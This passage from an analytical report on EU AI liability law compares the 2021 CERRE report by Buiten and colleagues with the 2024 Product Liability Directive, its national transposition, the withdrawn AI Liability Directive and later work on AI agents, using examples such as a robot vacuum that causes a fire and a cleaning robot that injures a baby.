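Buiten's proposal partly answers Wagner's objection, because an algorithm that falls short of the market leader would not be defective if improving it would cost more than the harm prevented. But the victim would have to show that a better design was feasible, which Buiten acknowledges is difficult. She also accepts a separate standard for design defects, although the 2021 report raised the concern that this would weaken protection against AI.

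Under the European Union's 2024 directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's ability to learn, its interaction with other products, its cybersecurity and any recalls. The EU did not adopt the failure-rate test or a risk-utility test. As the report recommended, an injury alone does not prove a defect.

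Under the rules the EU adopted, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, which rules out the harshest version of the result that Wagner feared. According to the European Union, producers cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect, so lengthy manuals would protect them less than the report expected. A court may also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective, but this does not settle how many failures make a product defective.

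For learning systems, the recitals come close to the rule the report rejected. They state that a producer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm, but the binding text still requires the product to be defective.

Buiten criticised the draft directive for keeping the test based on safety expectations, because people may trust AI too much or too little. She also noted that courts have sometimes allowed people to expect more safety than a product statistically delivers. In an EU court, a fleet's low overall injury rate would therefore be useful evidence but would not settle the case.

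### Proof: matched, except for healthcare

Proving a defect is especially hard when an AI system gives a wrong diagnosis, because nothing has visibly broken. Some scholars would reverse the burden of proof, so that the producer had to disprove the defect or the causal link. Buiten and colleagues object that this would shift too much risk to producers and depart sharply from the principles of the 1985 directive. They also expect some AI systems to record what they do, which could give victims better evidence than before. They prefer a lower standard of proof, possibly combined with duties to disclose evidence and rules that shift the cost of experts.

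This is hard to reconcile with the report's case study on healthcare, which calls it prudent to reverse the burden of proof for fault, causation or both. An exception for one sector would change less than a general rule, and fault matters in claims against doctors and hospitals rather than under the directive. But the case study also covers claims against producers, and its main reason for reversing the burden, that AI is opaque, applies equally to self-driving cars. The report's recommendations on product liability do not explain why patients should get more help than other victims.

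The consumer organisation BEUC argued for reversing the burden of proof. The German industry federation BDI thinks that even the EU's milder rules go too far. According to the German parliament's lobbying register (Bundestag Lobbyregister, 2026), BDI objects to the new disclosure duties and the rules that make claims easier to prove, arguing that they upset a balanced system and could encourage abusive claims. It wants courts to interpret them narrowly and protect trade secrets better.

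The European Union chose a solution close to the report's main recommendation. The victim still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link, but the directive makes this easier in several ways. In the case of the robot vacuum cleaner that burned down a house, they would work like this:

1. The owner presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the producer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results, while protecting trade secrets.
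2. If the producer fails to disclose it, the court presumes a defect. It also does so if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the fire.
3. If there is a defect and the damage is typical of it, the court presumes the causal link.
4. If the case is still excessively difficult to prove because the technology is so complex, the owner only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

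The producer can rebut each presumption. The EU explains in the recitals that the last step is meant to help victims without reversing the burden of proof. The owner would not have to explain how the AI works or why it makes the case hard to prove. Even so, once the owner has shown that a defect is likely, the producer must disprove it. In complex cases, the practical difference from a full reversal is that the victim must first show that a defect is likely.

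The directive has no special rule for patients, although its recitals mention innovative medical devices and machine learning as sources of complexity. It also has no general rule that shifts the cost of experts. A lower standard of proof does not settle what counts as a defect. A patient who received a wrong diagnosis must show that the software was probably less safe than people are entitled to expect, and it remains unclear how many wrong diagnoses people should expect.

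### Risks that nobody could have known: partly matched

A producer can avoid liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Buiten and colleagues expected this development-risk defence to matter more for AI, since a producer could argue that what a system would learn was unforeseeable. Abolishing the defence would protect consumers from gaps in knowledge about new technology but weaken incentives to innovate. The report suggested clarifying how the defence applies to AI.

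The European Union kept the defence but required that the defect be undiscoverable for as long as the producer controlled the product. A producer therefore cannot rely on ignorance at the time of sale if research revealed the problem later in that period. The test is the most advanced knowledge available to anyone, not what the producer knew.

The directive does not make clear whether the specific danger or the general risk must have been unknown. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that a robot would learn to approach heaters, but engineers know that learning systems can develop dangerous habits. The defence could therefore protect many AI producers if it depends on the specific habit, but would protect few if knowledge of the general risk is enough to rule it out. The statement in the recitals about unexpected behaviour favours the second, stricter reading.

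### How far have member states got?

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many were far behind in late summer. Only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of all 27 countries by the law firm Reed Smith. Twelve others had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

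Germany has since finished transposing the directive. Its parliament was due to vote on 8 October, according to Hausding (2026) in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, and a press release from that week, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirms that the law passed. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that it appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. At least four countries will therefore meet the deadline. Januschewsky adds that Austria's government had still not sent its parliament a bill by 4 December. In countries that miss the deadline, victims generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

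The rules will also differ somewhat between countries. The directive lets member states restrict the development-risk defence, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. Finland and Sweden have drafted a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties" for helping victims with proof. The directive does not expressly allow this, so courts may have to decide whether it is lawful.

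The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A robot vacuum cleaner first supplied in November 2026 will stay under the old rules even if it causes a fire in 2030, unless an update has changed it so much that it counts as a new product.

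## What did the report recommend for operators, and did it shape the AI Liability Directive?

Product liability does not help a victim if the product had no defect or if the person using it made the mistake. In an example from the European Commission's 2022 impact assessment, a company sends cleaning robots through a city while one employee supervises them remotely. A robot fails to recognise a colourful pushchair in front of a similarly patterned advertising banner, runs into it and injures the baby. The vision software may have been at fault, but the company may also have failed to install an update, or the employee may not have been watching. The CERRE report discusses when an operator, such as this company, should have to compensate the victim.

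### Why operators should stay liable

Buiten and colleagues give three reasons for keeping operators liable even though AI moves control to producers. Much AI still needs human supervision, and liability gives the supervisor a reason to pay attention. Even a highly autonomous system depends on its operator to use it properly and keep it updated. Operators also benefit from the system, so they should bear some of its costs.

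The need for supervision and updates is a reason to make operators liable when they are careless. Their benefit from the system could justify making them liable even when they are careful, since the cleaning company profits from its robots either way.

Fault-based liability covers only what the operator controls, which is not much when the system is autonomous. Someone harmed by a robot could therefore have a weaker claim than someone harmed by an ordinary machine. Courts would also have to decide how much care operators owe while the technology keeps changing, though the producer's instructions can help. Tesla, for example, made buyers agree to keep their hands on the wheel while Autopilot was on, so a driver who let go would have difficulty arguing that they had been careful.

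### Children, employees and animals

The law already holds people liable for harm caused by others they cannot fully control. Legal scholars have compared AI systems to children, employees and animals, but none of these comparisons settles which standard should apply to operators.

If the law treated operators like parents, they could often avoid liability by proving that they could not have prevented the harm. Any operator of a truly unpredictable system could make this argument, so the rule would not protect victims in the cases that worry lawmakers most.

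Animals are unpredictable too, but the rules for their owners differ between countries and sometimes within them. German law takes into account how dangerous the animal is and how useful it is to society. Strict liability for animals rests on the idea that they remain unusually dangerous even when the owner takes care, whereas AI is often expected to be safer than the people or machines it replaces. This contrast is weaker for a system that replaces nothing, such as a parcel drone over a street where nothing flew before.

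The cleaning company most resembles an employer. It has delegated a task to a robot in a way that puts the public at risk, so holding it liable would encourage it to use robots only where they are worth that risk. But employers' liability depends on control over the employee, which is hard to establish when a robot does something unexpected. Laws also differ on whether employers are strictly liable or can avoid liability by proving that they chose and managed the employee with care.

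### Three possible standards

The report sets out three options for operators. The first is fault-based liability with a higher duty of care, under which the law would specify how operators must choose, maintain and supervise their systems. The baby's parents would still have to prove that the cleaning company breached one of these duties and that the breach caused the collision. National courts would probably interpret the duties differently. For software that gives advice, the law would also have to define when relying on it is careless.

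Under the second option, a court would presume the company's fault, the causal link or both, and the company could rebut the presumption. Buiten and colleagues suggest that victims might prefer this even to strict liability, which still leaves them to prove causation. But the law would have to define the duty the company must show it met, and that duty shrinks as systems become more autonomous, to the point that an operator who can reasonably expect a system to work entirely by itself has no duty to watch it.

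Strict liability, the third option, would make the company pay even if no supervisor could have prevented the collision. Both sides would avoid an expensive dispute over fault, and national courts would be more likely to reach similar results. But in countries such as Germany, it would depart sharply from the usual rule. The report therefore recommends considering it only in sectors or applications where the risk is high enough to justify it.

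### Sector rules or an EU-wide list?

Common EU rules would give victims the same protection in every member state and spare operators from following different national rules. Buiten and colleagues doubt that this justifies a regime for all AI. While a technology is new, countries can learn from one another's different rules. An EU regime would also disrupt national liability systems that were built to be coherent. Its results would still vary, because national courts would apply it under their own procedures, as they do with EU rules on damages for breaches of competition law.

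The European Parliament had proposed a narrower regime, with strict liability for a list of high-risk AI systems that the EU would review at least every six months. The report raises several objections:

- The same technology can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, so a list of technologies would be too crude.
- Systems can change after sale, so regulators would have to keep reassessing them.
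- Parties would argue in court over whether a device is AI and whether it is high-risk, since the answer would decide which standard applies.
- Sector rules already cover many dangerous applications, such as vehicles and medical devices, so the list might add few new ones.

The report favours putting any strict liability into sector-specific laws, for example by extending the rules for cars, including compulsory insurance, to drones. Liability would then match the safety rules for the same products, and legislators, not courts, would decide its scope.

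The objection about context applies to a list of technologies, but a list can name uses instead. The EU's AI Act largely does this for safety, so such a list is feasible. The same list might not suit strict liability, however. The Act's high-risk category includes recruitment software, for example, which may discriminate against applicants but is unlikely to physically injure anyone.

Sector rules would also leave disputes about what they cover. For example, a court might have to decide whether a delivery robot on a pavement is a vehicle.

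The claim that sector rules already cover most high-risk AI is the weakest of the four. The report does not count the applications those rules leave out, and it draws conclusions about liability too quickly from safety rules. EU law regulates the safety of diagnostic software, but this does not make a hospital strictly liable for using it. Lawmakers would have to add liability rules sector by sector, and until they did, victims would depend on national law.

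General-purpose AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user across many programs and services, pose a harder problem because they belong to no single sector. One agent might book a flight, reorder medicine and unlock the front door for a courier. The report addresses part of this problem by stating that the risk of a general-purpose device would have to be determined for each use. The law professor Hacker (2022) similarly argues that high-risk liability should apply to general-purpose systems only in specific high-risk uses.

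Liability could therefore depend on the task an agent performs. An agent that drives a car would come under the rules for cars, whatever else it can do. This works when the task is part of a regulated activity, but many of the tasks agents perform are not. If an agent deletes a client's files, no sector rule is likely to apply, and the client must prove that the operator was careless. Such cases do not by themselves justify strict liability, because many of the losses will be modest and purely financial. But they make the general rules on proof more important than the report's focus on sectors suggests. Regulators have not filled this gap. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance on agents by April 2026.

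### Autonomy labels

An operator's duty to supervise depends on what the system can do alone, which buyers may not know. Long manuals are a poor way to tell them, because most people ignore long lists of warnings.

Buiten and colleagues suggest "autonomy labels", modelled on the EU's energy labels for appliances, to show buyers how much supervision a system needs. After an accident, a court could use the label to divide responsibility between the producer and the operator. For example, if the cleaning robots were labelled as needing constant remote supervision, an employee who looked away would be at fault. Responsibility would shift towards the producer if the robots were labelled fully autonomous.

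The drawback is that producers take on more liability by promising more autonomy, so they might label a system as needing supervision, or design it that way, even if a fully autonomous version would be safer. The report acknowledges this problem but does not solve it. A certifier could stop producers from understating what their systems can do, but could not make them build more autonomous ones. A single label would also be hard to write for a general-purpose agent, which may need close supervision when it makes payments and none when it sorts photographs.

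### What the Commission proposed in 2022

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive on 28 September 2022, together with the new Product Liability Directive. It covered fault-based claims under national law for damage caused by AI, whoever the defendant was, but left liability rules for transport alone. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)496* (2022), the proposal would have eased the burden of proof without reversing it. In the case of the pushchair, and assuming that the robot counted as high-risk under the AI Act, it would have worked like this:

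1. As under the new Product Liability Directive, the court can order disclosure once the parents have made their claim plausible. Here the order can go to the cleaning company as well as the robot's provider, for example for records of how the robot operated.
2. If the company is the defendant and refuses, the court presumes that it breached its duty of care. Otherwise, the parents must prove the breach, for example that the employee failed to supervise the robot as required.
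3. If the breach probably influenced what the robot did, the court presumes that it did so. The parents must still prove that the robot's action injured the baby.
4. The company can rebut either presumption.

For high-risk AI, the presumption of causation would not apply if the defendant showed that the victim could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link. For other AI, it would apply only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove. It would apply to people using AI privately only if they had materially interfered with the system's operation, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to do so.

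The proposal therefore addressed causation more than fault. If everyone at the cleaning company had done their job and the robot still hit the pushchair, the parents would have had no claim against the company under these rules. The proposal thus left open the gap in establishing fault that the CERRE report had identified.

The European Commission had also considered strict liability. Its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2022) describes three options. Option 1 eased the burden of proof. Option 2 also eased it and added strict liability for AI uses with a particular risk profile, possibly with compulsory insurance. Option 3, which the Commission preferred, combined the measures in option 1 with a review, after five years, of whether strict liability and compulsory insurance were needed.

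In the full impact assessment, options 1 and 3 each received 24 points across six criteria, and option 2 received 21. The Commission chose option 3 partly on political grounds, because the promised review partly gave the Parliament and most non-business respondents to its consultation what they wanted. Most businesses that responded considered strict liability disproportionate.

### Did the report influence the proposal?

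The report and the proposal agree on the main point, preferring easier proof to general strict liability while leaving room for strict liability in particular uses. The impact assessment rated option 2 lower partly because lawmakers would have had to define exactly which products it covered before anyone knew how those products would operate. Buiten and colleagues had made a similar argument against a high-risk list.

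The proposal also differed substantially from the report. It applied to AI in almost every sector, while the report doubted that the EU needed a regime for AI in general. The Commission limited the disruption to national law, however, by harmonising only a few rules on evidence. The report suggested lowering the standard of proof, but the proposal left that standard to national law and relied on presumptions. The proposal did not include autonomy labels.

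The names "Buiten", "Peitz" and "CERRE" do not appear in the main text of the explanatory memorandum, the executive summary, or the text and footnotes of the impact assessment's introduction. A citation could still appear in the memorandum's footnotes or elsewhere in the impact assessment, which runs to more than 230 pages. In the memorandum, the European Commission credits its 2019 Expert Group and three external studies: a comparison of European liability laws, a behavioural study of consumers and an economic study.

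Annex 11 of the impact assessment does not cite the report in its account of its data and model. The two address different questions, although both cover robot vacuum cleaners, one of the report's three test cases, which suggests a possible link. The report considers who should pay when a robot burns down a house, while the annex models the vacuum cleaner market to estimate how much demand for robots would rise if proof were easier. The annex's example of an injury is a South Korean woman whose hair was caught in a robot vacuum cleaner as she slept.

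The annex is also weak evidence for the proposal. The European Commission reports an estimated welfare gain of €30 million to €54 million for robot vacuum cleaners alone. The estimate is based on the assumption that greater legal certainty would make consumers value these robots 3% to 6% more. The higher figure comes from a survey in which people were willing to pay 6% more for a smart lawnmower with liability insurance, which protects the owner from having to pay. The proposal would instead have made it easier to sue the owner.

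Officials from the Commission's justice department, which prepared the proposal, had taken part in CERRE's discussions, but this does not show that CERRE changed anyone's mind. The Expert Group, the Parliament's resolution and the opposition from businesses could explain the similarities without the report.

### Withdrawal and what followed

The proposal made little progress. The Parliament published a complementary impact assessment on 19 September 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive*. Poland, which chaired the Council of member-state governments in the first half of 2025, was interested in continuing the work, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. But on 11 February 2025 the Commission adopted a work programme that listed the proposal for withdrawal.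 The stated reason was "no foreseeable agreement", according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*.

The announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance had criticised EU regulation of AI at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) acknowledges that American opposition may have influenced the decision, but says the proposal already had poor prospects. The European Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025, and its notice, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), appeared in the Official Journal on 6 October.

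IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports another reason for the withdrawal. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across the EU. In 2022 the Commission had presented it as a way to prevent fragmentation. Virkkunen's argument had some merit, because the proposal set only minimum rules that countries could have exceeded. But withdrawing it left them with no common minimum rules on proof in fault-based claims.

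A study commissioned by the European Parliament (2025) and published that July drew the opposite conclusion from the same concern. According to the summary in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, it found that neither the new Product Liability Directive nor the withdrawn proposal dealt adequately with AI. It recommended strict liability for high-risk AI under a single EU regulation, which would apply directly in every member state. It also argued that 27 different regimes are especially burdensome for small and medium-sized firms.

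This is close to the regime that Buiten and colleagues advised against. They valued differences between countries because countries could learn from them, while the study emphasised their cost to firms. A start-up that rents out cleaning robots in ten countries has to understand ten sets of rules now, but it may be years before enough cases reach the courts for anyone to learn which rules work best.

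In September 2026, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* still described AI liability in the EU as governed by the new Product Liability Directive, national law and the AI Act, unless a future proposal changed this. Of these, it is mainly national law that covers operators' liability.

CERRE returned to liability in July 2026 with *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a paper on AI agents that shop for consumers. Busch (2026) warns that existing rules give little guidance on whether the consumer, the firm that provides the agent or the trader should bear the loss when an agent buys the wrong product or makes a payment it should not have made. CERRE's summary of the paper does not mention the 2021 report, but Busch also wants the rules to depend on how autonomous the agent is, with different treatment for an agent that asks the consumer to confirm every step and one that buys on its own.
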